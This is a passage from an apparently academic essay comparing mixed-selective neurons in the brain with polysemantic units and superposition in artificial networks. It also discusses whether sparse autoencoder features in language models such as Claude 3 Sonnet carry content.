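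Restricting natural representations to organisms would exclude the firing pin. *Representation Re-construed* defends a version of this restriction, on which scientists attribute such representations only to systems they think of as organisms. But the restriction alone wouldn't exclude adrenaline, which rises in response to threats and presumably evolved to do so. Ramsey mentions adrenaline as something we wouldn't normally call a representation. Artiga accepts consequences of this kind and argues that detector states in animals, plants and bacteria are genuine representations, including the state that makes a carnivorous plant close its leaves when prey touches the hairs inside them. If Artiga is right, a mixed neuron could easily be a representation too, but in a sense that also applies to the plant's state.

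### A mixed cell and a mixer tap

A mixed-selective neuron looks like a weaker candidate for a representation than an edge detector. A linear mixed cell can fire at the same rate, such as 15 spikes per second, for object A under rule 2 and object B under rule 1, so it is hard to say what learning could have recruited it to indicate. A nonlinear cell that fires fast only for object B under rule 2 is a stronger candidate, because its fast firing reliably indicates that combination.

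The contrast with edge detectors is also less sharp than it seems. In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, the philosopher Marco Facchin points out that neurons known for their sensitivity to the direction of motion also respond to a stimulus's size, speed and position on the retina. Facchin adds that Dretske's account needs a learning period that fixes a cell's function and then ends, whereas brains keep reorganizing. Adults, for example, can adapt to goggles that invert what they see. A mixed cell whose selectivity changes over weeks of training would have no obvious moment when its function became fixed.

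But Ramsey's main objection could apply even to a reliable cell. A cell that indicated "B and rule 2" without error would still be a relay if it only passed on the effect of that combination. For the same reason, showing that an apparently mixed cell is really pure wouldn't show that it is a representation.

A mixer tap suggests that a neuron doesn't count as a representation just because it is one coordinate of a population whose joint activity later circuits use. Suppose that raising the tap's lever increases the total flow and turning it changes the share of hot water. At 10 liters a minute and 60 percent hot, the hot pipe carries 6 liters a minute and the cold pipe carries 4. Each pipe's flow depends on both settings, and the hot pipe would also carry 6 liters a minute if the total were 12 and the share 50 percent. The two flows together determine both settings. The drain and the boiler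 even correspond to different later circuits, since the drain receives the sum and the boiler responds only to the hot water, yet the pipes don't represent the lever's position.

The prefrontal population seems to differ from the pipes in how flexibly the brain uses its activity. In the experiment by Mante and colleagues, motion moved the population along the same axis under both cues but affected the monkeys' choices much more under one of them. Ward (2026) proposes the related condition that a state that directs behavior is a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviors. But flexible routing alone doesn't defeat the comparison with the pipes, because a valve can also send water to either the bath or the shower.

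A simple device can less easily match neural activity that stands in for something absent. Warden and Miller's monkeys used their memory of two absent objects either to recognize a sequence or to reproduce it. A tap that keeps running after someone presses it also preserves the effect of a past event, but that effect can't later be used for such different tasks. While rats ran in a wheel, their hippocampal activity predicted which arm of a maze they would enter next, which a mere detector of their current location wouldn't have done. These findings are better evidence of representation than any tuning curve, though they concern populations and don't show that each cell has content.

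Ramsey accepts that some theories meet the challenge. Classical theories of cognition, which treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols, often include internal models of the world. If an animal can succeed by reasoning about a model, the best explanation is that the model's parts stand for parts of the world. Sprevak replies that neuroscientists also explain success this way. A receptor may not be a representation by itself but may become one through its role in a wider model. Ramsey would then need another reason to accept the classical models and reject the neural ones. On this view, whether a mixed cell is a representation depends on whether its population works as a model.

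### Does resemblance supply the missing job?

A map represents a region because relations between its parts match relations between places. Paweł Gładziejewski has turned this idea into a set of conditions for structural representation, and Facchin sets them out. The parts of the representation must correspond one-to-one to parts of what it represents, and a relation between its parts must match a relation between the corresponding parts. This similarity must guide action, be able to do so when what is represented isn't currently affecting the representation, and allow the user to detect errors.

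Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argued in 2017 that such a similarity is causally relevant. If someone moves the towns on a map to the wrong places, travelers who rely on it will get lost more often. A firing pin doesn't depend on similarity in this way, because the trigger's effect on the pin is enough to make it work. On this view, a single neuron is at most part of a structural representation, like a dot on a map. A mixed-selective neuron could therefore contribute to a representation without being one.

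Facchin argues that nobody has observed a structural representation in neural activity, and mixed-selective neurons are central to the argument. If neurons are the parts of a neural map, a neuron that responds to several things is like a dot that stands for both Paris and Rome. A map can still be useful with a few such dots, but in the brain such neurons are typical. If we say that the neuron stands for both things, an animal may succeed because the map is accurate about one of them, even though it is inaccurate about the other, so the map's accuracy no longer explains the animal's success.

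Facchin also cites evidence that neurons with several targets can be useful. During early development, more sites in the motor cortex come to represent more than one limb as control of movement improves. If the motor cortex were a map of the body, that map would be getting worse as the animal's movement improved. This is only a correlation, since many other things change during development. Researchers have also suggested that some of these neurons control whole actions, in which case the correct map would be of actions, not limbs.

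A defender could reply that the parts of a neural map needn't be neurons. In the two-cell code for the values of two foods, the sum of the firing rates corresponds to X and the difference to Y, so the mapping is one-to-one even though both cells are mixed. Facchin sets aside arbitrary ways of dividing up a vehicle because the brain couldn't exploit them, but a sum or difference that a later neuron computes isn't arbitrary in this sense.

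This reply makes it difficult to tell a map from a receptor. The sum of the two cells' firing rates exceeds their difference exactly when X exceeds Y, so a relation between the rates matches a relation between the foods. But the sum exceeds the difference exactly when the second cell fires above its resting rate. An animal that read only the second cell would therefore choose the better food just as well as one that computed the sum and the difference and compared them.

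Morgan (2013) examined the distinction between indicators and structural representations in *Representations gone mental*, and Nirshberg and Shapiro (2021) argued that indicators are a kind of structural representation, so any difference is one of degree. In a thermometer, for example, a higher column of mercury corresponds to a higher temperature, so the relations between its states match the relations between temperatures. The same is true of a neuron whose firing rate rises with expected reward, even if the neuron has mixed selectivity for the reward's size and probability. The linear cell's firing rates don't match the conditions themselves in this way, because it fires at 15 in two different conditions.

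Facchin objects that a neuron's possible firing rates can't be parts of one physical vehicle, because they occur at different times, whereas the parts of a map all exist together. A neuron can't fire at 5 and 20 spikes per second at once. The objection also applies to a population's whole space of possible activity, but not to the sum and difference in the two-cell code, which exist at the same moment. Facchin also accepts that the relations among a set of states might explain why each state has its content, and notes that Ramsey used "structural representation" for states of this kind. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call a structural representation.

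Even if the brain contains structural representations, they may not meet Ramsey's challenge. Facchin (2021) argues in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* that some receptors satisfy all of Gładziejewski's conditions. Since receptors are mere causal intermediaries, Facchin concludes that structural representations are too. Someone who finds Gładziejewski's conditions convincing could instead conclude that a receptor may be a representation if it guides action, works when its target isn't affecting it and allows the animal to detect errors. Facchin's argument shows that we can't easily count maps as representations and reject every receptor, but it doesn't determine which judgment to give up.

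### Brette's objection to neural codes

The neuroscientist Romain Brette criticizes the idea that neurons encode things, but he doesn't reject internal models. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), he argues that a neural code depends on experimental details that the neuron's response doesn't carry. An experimenter who knows that the rule is constant can identify the object from a mixed cell's firing rate. The rest of the brain can't do this unless it gets information about the rule from elsewhere.

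Brette also argues that codes carry information only by reference to things whose meaning is already known, and that they can't represent relations, which an animal needs to build a model of its surroundings. Finally, an experimenter measures a firing rate over a chosen period, whereas a spike occurs at a particular time and affects other neurons. Those neurons may in turn affect the one that fired, so the brain isn't a chain in which each stage decodes the one before.

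Brette's point about experimental details counts strongly against calling a single mixed cell a code for the object. It counts less against a population that carries both the object and the rule, because the rule is the detail that the single cell leaves out. Researchers can check this by testing cross-condition generalization, though a code that survives a change of rule might still fail when something else changes. Even if the code passes, Brette's other objections remain. Brette thinks a spike from a mixed cell is better understood as an action within a network than as a message about an object and a rule.

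### Egan: content as a gloss

Frances Egan keeps the practice of attributing content but denies that content is part of the explanation. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, which summarizes a 2025 book, Egan distinguishes a computational theory from an informal "gloss" on it. The theory specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the algorithm it uses and the neural structures that implement it. It also includes facts about the environment, such as which external properties reliably correlate with which internal states. Egan thinks the theory is enough to explain why the animal succeeds.

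According to the theory, the cell fires fast only for object B under rule 2 because, in the monkey's task, its total input exceeds a threshold only when B is on the screen and rule 2 is in force. If fast firing helps produce the correct eye movement, these facts explain why the monkey looks the right way. "The cell represents B under rule 2" is a gloss that connects this mechanism to the ability we wanted to understand.

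The gloss can vary with what a researcher wants to explain. Egan's example is the frog's response to flies, which a theorist could describe as representing a fly, food or a small dark moving thing. The best choice depends on whether the theorist wants to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival or how the mechanism works. Similarly, "B under rule 2" may suit an account of the mixed cell's inputs, and "look left" may suit an account of the monkey's behavior, but neither would be the cell's only correct content.

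Glosses also let us distinguish accurate states from mistakes. If the cell fires fast under rule 1, its firing is an error relative to the gloss "B under rule 2". Without a gloss, we can say that an unusual cause produced the firing and that the monkey may look the wrong way, but not that the cell misrepresented anything. Egan's view therefore removes the need to find a unique content for a mixed cell, but it also implies that a neuron can be mistaken only relative to how someone describes it.

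### Heemskerk: content as part of the explanation

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standards for including content in a theory and argues that some neuroscience meets them. By these standards, researchers must distinguish neural states partly by their content, and something other than the researchers' interests must determine that content. A change in content must also change what the system does or how it does it.

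Heemskerk's main example is Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face-selective cells in macaques. Chang and Tsao described faces using 25 dimensions of shape, such as changes in the hairline and the width of the face, and 25 dimensions of appearance, such as skin texture. On average, each cell encoded about six of these dimensions. Each cell's response depended on a weighted sum of the face's values, so the cells are a good example of linear mixing. For instance, a cell with weights of 3 and 1 for two dimensions would respond equally to faces with values of (1, 0) and (0, 3). Although each cell responds equally to many different faces, Chang and Tsao could reconstruct a face accurately from about 200 cells.

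Most cells in one region were tuned to shape and most in another to appearance, but both kinds computed a weighted sum. Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao could therefore distinguish the two kinds only by their content. Egan could answer that sums with different weights are different mathematical functions. Heemskerk replies that if we ignored what the weights measure, they would be arbitrary numbers, and we would learn little from them about how the animal recognizes faces.

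To limit what a cell can represent, Heemskerk considers what can affect the cell and what later parts of the brain can recover from its firing. A linear mixed cell might fire at 5 spikes per second for A under rule 1, 10 for A under rule 2, 15 for B under rule 1 and 20 for B under rule 2. The table shows what two all-or-nothing readers could recover from this cell's firing without noise.

| The reader responds above | Conditions that activate it | What the reader can recover |
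|---|---|---|
| 12 spikes per second | B under either rule | Whether the object is B |
| 17 spikes per second | B under rule 2 | Whether it is B under rule 2 |

If every reader has the lower threshold, the rule still affects the cell's rate, and a researcher could still decode it, but the brain couldn't. On Heemskerk's view, the cell would then represent the object but not the rule. This view gives the question a definite answer that doesn't depend on the researcher's interests, but applying it requires evidence about later circuits that researchers seldom have. Heemskerk acknowledges that Chang and Tsao mainly showed what they themselves could decode.

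These limits exclude distinctions the brain can't register, but they don't exclude every stray cause. Pressure on a closed eye activates retinal cells, and later areas register the result. Heemskerk recommends focusing on representations that serve an ability directed at the outside world, such as recognizing faces. This could help exclude pressure, but it brings back the problem of deciding which ability a cell serves.

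Egan could also accept most of Heemskerk's facts without changing position. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan says that the usually causal relation between a neural state and an experimental variable is an essential part of the theory. If recognition is explained by how a face's shape relates to a cell's firing and how later cells use that firing, Egan can say that the theory already includes everything that matters. Heemskerk calls some of those facts content. To show that this is more than a choice of words, Heemskerk needs a case where two theories include the same causal facts, but only the one that also attributes content explains what the animal can do.

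### Can researchers find vehicles without assuming content?

Egan thinks vehicles are real even though their content is a gloss. Mace and Roskies argue that this combination is unstable, because neuroscientists use content to find the vehicles. Researchers look for activity that correlates with something they take to be its content, such as a feature of a stimulus. They then revise the supposed content, the computation and the vehicle together. They may start with one cell's firing rate as the vehicle and end up with the timing of its spikes or the activity of a whole circuit. If content is necessary for this work, Mace and Roskies see no good reason to leave it out of the theory. This objection goes beyond Mace's separate worry about how to identify the same vehicle in another brain.

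Egan replies that an experimental variable helps to determine content but isn't itself content. A researcher may begin by supposing that a cell represents edges, use this idea to find the relevant mechanism, and then revise the idea. Even if the initial guess about content helped in the search, the finished theory may not need it. Egan also notes that scientists want their theories to apply in environments where the original gloss wouldn't fit.

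Mixed cells make Mace and Roskies's objection more pressing. In the two-cell code, researchers who look for activity that tracks the values of two foods will find the sum and the difference of the cells' firing rates. If they look instead for activity that tracks the average value and which food is better, they will find the individual cells. The recordings fit both descriptions, and the variables researchers choose affect which vehicles they find.

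Egan can choose between them without relying on content, by using the stimulation experiments that would distinguish the readers of the two-cell code. If later neurons respond only to the sum, the mechanism uses the sum, whatever anyone takes it to be about. Egan's reply is therefore convincing as long as such experiments are possible and give a clear result. If the later neurons respond to many different mixtures of the two rates, researchers will have to decide which responses belong to the ability they are trying to explain. Egan accepts that scientists describe that ability in terms of content from the start, as when they say that a monkey knows where an object is, but denies that the explanation has to use those terms too.

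## Are polysemantic units in artificial networks the same phenomenon?

A polysemantic unit responds to unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. The leading explanation for such units is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a cat, that the layer encodes along a direction in its activation space, which has one axis for each unit. A layer with 100 units can have at most 100 directions at right angles to each other, so if it encodes more than 100 features, some of their directions must overlap.

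### Three features in two dimensions

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea with colors. Suppose a layer has only two units and has to encode amounts of red, green and blue. Each color gets a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two:

red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The layer's activity is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the amount of its color. To read a color back, we multiply the activity by that color's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and add the results. Doing this with two different colors' directions gives −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. Pure red therefore gives a reading of 1 for red, but also −0.5 for green and for blue. These unwanted readings are called interference. Many artificial networks apply a function called a ReLU, which replaces negative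 numbers with zero and here removes all the interference.

| Colors present | Activity | Readings for red, green, blue | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two colors are present, the readings for those colors are correct but half as strong. When all three are present (white), the activity is the same as when none are (black), so no method of reading the activity could tell white from black.

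The errors matter less if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each of the three is present in 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is present in about 13.5 percent of inputs and two or more in only 0.7 percent. The layer can then represent a third feature with only rare errors. If each were present in half of inputs, two or more would be present in half of all inputs.

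Both units in this layer are polysemantic. The first unit's activation goes up for red and down for green and blue, and the second's goes up for green and down for blue.

### The toy models of 2022 and later theory

The current account comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They note that the idea is older and closely related to population codes in neuroscience, but they wanted an unambiguous demonstration. They trained small networks to pass a list of features, x, through a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

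x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the features' directions, and b contains a learned adjustment for each feature. A negative adjustment can remove small positive interference. Each feature was absent with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. Errors on more important features added more to the training loss.

With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a network without the ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, no matter how sparse the features were. A network with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became sparser, it encoded more of them, at first by placing two features in opposite directions along one dimension. In other runs, the features formed triangles like the one above, pentagons, and more complicated shapes.

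In these models, the researchers choose the features, so they can check that the network encodes more of them than it has dimensions. Nobody has a list of the features in a real network. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalize, and they suspect that the neat shapes are partly specific to the toy model.

Later theory has worked out how many active features a decoder can recover. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that a decoder using fixed weighted sums needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as k² if it must work for every combination of k active features. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activity needs a number roughly proportional to k. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied a simpler ReLU decoder with features that are either present or absent. If the directions are suitably spread out, this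 decoder can identify every set of up to about √d active features in a layer with d dimensions. It can also identify nearly all random sets up to a much larger size, about d/log n, where n is the total number of features. These limits would be relevant to a brain that used superposition, because a downstream neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum is more like the ReLU decoder than the one that searches.

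### Mixed selectivity, polysemanticity and superposition

Mixed selectivity concerns how a unit's response depends on task variables, while polysemanticity concerns whether the inputs that cause the response are related to each other. Researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. For example, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn et al., 2023) describes neurons with mixed selectivity as representing multiple unrelated features, which is closer to the usual meaning of polysemanticity. Superposition depends on how many features a whole layer encodes, so it isn't a property of a single unit.

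A cell that fires fast only for object B under rule 2 has nonlinear mixed selectivity, but it isn't polysemantic in the ordinary sense, because it responds to one combination. A unit that responds to cats alone and to cars alone is more like a cell that fires for "object B or rule 2".

Neither kind of response requires superposition. In the two-cell code for the values of two foods, both cells respond to both foods, but the foods' directions are perpendicular, so each value can be read without interference from the other. If the features were cats and cars, both cells would be polysemantic. Shi and colleagues make the same point by starting with one feature per unit and rotating the directions by 45 degrees. Each unit then responds to both features, but rotating the directions back restores the original code exactly.

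Superposition of unrelated features always makes at least some units polysemantic, because a layer with one feature per unit can't encode more features than it has units.

Something like the rotated case occurs in trained networks. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks and looked for parts whose removal would damage one task and spare another. They compared, for example, responding in the direction opposite a stimulus with reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. The table shows how cleanly they could separate these two tasks for each of two activation functions, with a score of 0 meaning that they couldn't.

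| What the researchers removed | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Sets of perpendicular directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |

In the tanh networks, most units contributed similarly to both tasks, so removing units damaged both. Removing certain directions, however, damaged mainly one task. This shows that a network can have mixed units and still use separate directions for different tasks, though it doesn't show how many features the networks encode.

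Most experiments that show mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex can't reveal superposition, because they vary so few things. For example, representing the objects and tasks in Warden and Miller's sequence task takes far fewer directions than the number of cells recorded. Nonlinear mixing also adds dimensions, since a population with cells for x, y and their product represents two variables in three dimensions, whereas superposition packs many features into fewer dimensions. And a task variable such as the current rule has a value on every trial, while superposition works best when most features are absent. The usual arguments for why mixing is useful in brains therefore don't show that brains use superposition.

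"Superposition" also has an older meaning, which Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) discuss in *From superposition to sparse codes*. In this sense, a network uses superposition if its activity for two things together is the sum of its activities for each alone. They found that a vision network's activities for an image of an elephant and an image of a pink ball added up to something close to its activity for an image of both. A layer can add activities in this way even if it has more dimensions than features.

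### Why do units become polysemantic?

Elhage and colleagues attribute polysemanticity to a network having too few units for the features it represents. If they are right, polysemanticity should decrease when a network has more units. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Kong and colleagues that fits this prediction. Kong's group split units into several with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of connections the same. Measures of polysemanticity fell and accuracy on logical tasks rose, most of all where many features had been sharing units.

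Units can also become polysemantic by accident during training. Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied small models with at least as many units as features, so every feature could have had its own unit. Random starting weights sometimes favored the same unit for several features. Noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activity, could then preserve that arrangement.

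Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found overlapping codes in a network that had more hidden units than it needed. The network had 16 inputs and 16 hidden units, and was trained to detect whether both inputs in any of eight specified pairs were on. Eight hidden units, one per pair, would have been enough and would have avoided interference, but the trained network used several units for each pair, and one unit responded to four pairs. The code still worked because inputs from different pairs shared fewer units. Inputs 3 and 11, a specified pair, both excited six units that counted as evidence for "yes". Inputs 3 and 4, from different pairs, shared only two such units, and also jointly excited a unit that counted as evidence for "no".

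Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because they far outnumber codes with one unit per pair, a hypothesis they say still needs more evidence or a proof. Overlap would then be the typical result of training, whereas Lecomte and colleagues describe it as an accident of chance initial conditions.

In some layers, nothing favors features lining up with individual units. Elhage and colleagues point out that if a layer has no activation function, we can rotate its activity and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the network's behavior. Polysemantic units are therefore unsurprising in such a layer. An activation function that acts on each unit separately removes this freedom and makes features more likely to line up with units.

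All of these causes could operate in one network, and according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. Polysemantic units are also hard to identify. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found that the inputs that most activate random directions show coherent patterns about as often as those that most activate trained units. The question of whether units are polysemantic for lack of room or by accident resembles the dispute over whether mixed cells in the prefrontal cortex are useful or a by-product of random wiring. In both cases, the responses of a single cell or unit can't settle the question.

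### Tests applied to both brains and networks

Klindt and colleagues tested whether directions that combine units are easier to interpret than single units, using the same method on an image-recognition network and on brains. They found candidate directions by grouping images that produced similar patterns of activity and taking the center of each group. They then scored each direction by the similarity among the five images that activated it most. They measured similarity with another artificial network, whose similarity scores agreed reasonably well with people's judgments for the early layers of an image network.

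In the network, 256 such directions scored higher for interpretability on average than the layer's 256 units. The combined directions were also more interpretable in recordings from 449 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, in 159 neurons from a face-selective region, and in human brain scans. In the scans, the directions also matched better across people and sessions than single measurement points did. Klindt and colleagues think this suggests the brain may use superposition.

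The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Combined directions would also be easier to interpret than single neurons if the features were perpendicular but rotated away from the neurons. The same gap between units and directions appeared in untrained networks, so it needn't reflect anything a network has learned. In the brain data, a direction that pools many noisy neurons will tend to be less noisy than any one of them, which could make the images that activate it most more alike. The study does show that single neurons aren't always the easiest parts of a brain to interpret, even in a face-selective region where an earlier study had emphasized their interpretability.

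If the features were rotated arbitrarily, we would not expect different brains or networks to share the same rotation. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, ask whether the tuning of individual neurons is arbitrary. Many common measures can't answer this because they compare the geometry of whole populations and ignore what each neuron responds to. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* examines why certain axes would be special. Cells selective for faces or food might reflect how much these things matter to people, but artificial networks that have no information about this importance also contain units selective for particular categories. The study therefore tests whether activation functions and similar constraints make some axes better for performing a task.

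Some neurons in V4, a visual area, resemble the toy models' pairs of opposite features. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes cells whose firing changes gradually between the images that activate them most and those that activate them least. Such a cell could represent two features in opposite directions, but it could equally represent one feature that varies between two extremes.

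Superposition also complicates direct comparisons between brains and networks. Researchers often show both the same images and measure whether images that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, proved that common measures of this kind depend on how each system arranges its features, as well as on which features it encodes. If two systems each encode the same n features in m units, with independent random directions, the expected similarity is roughly

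m / (m + n)

Two systems with the same 1,000 features in 100 units score about 0.09 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In simulations, a pair of systems that shared only some features could score higher than a pair that shared all of them, if the second pair packed its features more tightly.

Liu and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe activity using a few active features from a long list. When they compared the recovered features instead of the raw activity, the match was nearly perfect as long as the layer had enough units. In existing vision and language models, the recovered features also matched better than the raw activity. A low similarity score between a brain area and a network is therefore weak evidence that they encode different things. However, the calculation assumes uncorrelated features and unrelated directions, and two systems that learn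 from similar images may well arrange their features in similar ways.

Saha and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing brains with selected directions instead of whole layers. In vision models, the directions that carried an image's content predicted activity in higher visual areas, while those that carried its style predicted activity in lower ones. The same units contributed to both sets of directions, so a search for specialized units would have missed this similarity between brains and networks.

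### Multimodal units and concept cells

Goh and colleagues (2021) found the closest artificial counterpart to the Halle Berry neuron in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. One of CLIP's units responds to pictures of spiders and to written references to Spider-Man. Elhage and colleagues mention other units in vision models that respond to famous people, emotions or geographic regions.

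Adler and colleagues give the Spider-Man unit as an example of polysemanticity, because a spider and a superhero are very different. But someone who knows the character could say the unit responds to a single theme. As with the Halle Berry neuron, the description that seems right depends on whether we count the triggers as related.

Concept cells are a poor precedent for units that respond to unrelated things, because a concept cell's triggers are usually related. Ivanitskiy and colleagues introduce superposition with a neuron that responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who starred in the same series. If the only aim were to avoid interference, a shared cell should combine things that rarely occur together, such as an actress and a type of bridge. But related features can also share directions. Shi and colleagues describe models by Prieto and colleagues (2026) in which features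 that often occur together help to reconstruct each other and form clusters. Concept cells look more like these clusters than like the triangle of colors.

CLIP's units resemble concept cells mainly in what activates them. Concept cells can acquire new triggers within minutes, whereas CLIP's connections are fixed after training. Concept cells also fire during recall, while a unit in CLIP's image network responds only to the picture the network is processing.

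Researchers can examine an artificial unit far more thoroughly than a biological neuron. They probably miss most of the stimuli that activate a concept cell, but they can show CLIP millions of images and check whether its Spider-Man unit also responds to anything unrelated to spiders.

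## Which ways of assigning content to neurons carry over to artificial features?

The hardest tests to run on neurons are routine in an artificial network, because researchers can record every unit, repeat an input exactly, change any connection and measure what happens. This makes it easier to get evidence about how the network responds and what information it uses. But an artificial network has no evolutionary history, so anyone applying a theory based on biological function has to appeal to the network's training instead. Researchers also can't directly observe which features a network encodes, so they usually find candidates by training a second network, whose design affects what they find.

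### How a sparse autoencoder works

The second network is often a sparse autoencoder. Its first layer turns the original network's activity, x, into a long list of feature activations, and its second layer tries to rebuild x from them. If feature i has the direction dᵢ and the activation fᵢ, the rebuilt activity is

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a learned constant. Training minimizes the error in x̂ plus a penalty on the activations:

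loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The penalty keeps most activations at zero, so a few features have to account for each input. Researchers call the list of directions a dictionary. It can have many more entries than the layer has dimensions, and it would need the extra entries if the layer uses superposition.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token (a word or part of a word), and the activity reconstructed from them accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the original. Although the training loss does not reward interpretability, a random sample of features was easier to interpret than a random sample of the model's own units, which typically responded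 in several unrelated contexts.

### Response and use in the Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The table sorts the evidence into the four kinds Pohl and colleagues distinguish.

| Kind of evidence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Claude 3 Opus, another model, rated about 1,000 activating passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match) | The strongest activations all matched well, but weaker ones included other landmarks and bridges |
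| Sensitivity | The model read the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages | The feature was the most active one, on average, in every example |
| Invariance | Researchers compared languages, and text with pictures | The feature responded to all of them, although the dictionary's training used only text |
| Use | Researchers fixed the feature at 10 times its maximum activation | The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge |

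Only the first test produced scores. Templeton and colleagues say they struggled to measure sensitivity rigorously because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of texts about a concept.

They also use "specificity" to mean that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, whereas Pohl and colleagues use it to mean how much of the variation in a response the concept explains. Suppose 10 of 1,000 passages mention the bridge, and a feature responds to 5 of those and to nothing else. The feature would get a perfect rating in the first sense, because the passage mentions the bridge whenever the feature is active. But on the measures in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, its specificity is 0.78 and its sensitivity is 0.44, because it misses half the mentions and nothing explains which ones it misses.

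The weak responses to other landmarks raise the same question as a concept cell's weaker response to a second person. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength might indicate how confident the model is or how central the bridge is to the text. They also suggest that it might reflect interference from overlapping features, a flaw in the dictionary or a slightly wrong label. A weak response to another landmark is an error if it comes from interference, but correct if activation strength indicates how closely something is related to the bridge.

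Fixing a feature at 10 times its maximum shows what it can make the model do, but not what the model normally uses it for. Setting a feature to zero when it is naturally active is a better test. Templeton and colleagues did this for a text in which John says he wants to be alone and the model has to complete "John feels". Removing either of two features, one for a wish to be alone and one for expressions of sadness, reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" more than removing any other. Several more active features, such as one for the word "be" in "want to be", had less effect. How strongly a feature is active is therefore an unreliable guide to how much the model uses it, even when researchers can observe the whole model.

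Another feature provides better evidence about misrepresentation. It responded to a Python program in which the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt". It also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages and to errors such as division by zero, but not to "rihgt" in ordinary English, so it isn't just a typo detector. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at a high value while the model was given correct code, the model produced an error message. When they fixed it at a strongly negative value while the model was given faulty code, the model produced the output the code would have produced without the mistake. In both cases, the model behaved as if it had been given a different program. Few experiments on neurons come this close to causing a specific misrepresentation on demand.

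### What reads a feature?

Two features can respond to nearly the same things and still have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that respond to the word "green" when someone asks a model for the color of grass. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second changes nothing. The second feature feeds into features that produce hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colors on web pages. When someone asks for the hex value of green, suppressing it changes the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

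Sensitivity and specificity would barely distinguish these two features, but the downstream components that read them do. It is less clear whether their contents differ. Naming the color green and writing its hex code are both correct only if the color is green, so a theory that bases content on downstream use could assign "green" to both features and say that the model uses them for different purposes. It could also give the second feature a narrower content, such as "a hex code for green comes next". Identifying the downstream components shows which behavior depends on a feature, but not how much of that behavior's purpose to include in the feature's content.

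Anthropic also tested whether information about a feature's readers helps to predict its effects. The researchers assembled 10 groups of three to five features with similar triggers. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed, and the researchers asked another model to identify that feature. A score of 0 is perfect, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
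|---|---|
| The text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| That text, plus the features it feeds into | 0.381 |
| Both, plus the words it directly makes more likely | 0.355 |

Looking at the readers helped more than looking at the triggers alone, but the predictions were still much closer to guessing than to perfect. This may be partly because a feature has so many readers. Every later layer can use activity from the middle of a language model, and different components can combine it with other signals in different ways. The problem of readers that respond to a mixture arises here on a much larger scale.

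The readers in this experiment are also features of a transcoder, a network that researchers train to imitate parts of the original model in more readable pieces. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare it to a model organism in biology, because researchers study a convenient substitute and assume that the original works the same way. In one experiment they discuss, a model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced a feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The original model gave this answer, so a badly inaccurate transcoder would probably have predicted effects that didn't appear. Šekrst and Geld think this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

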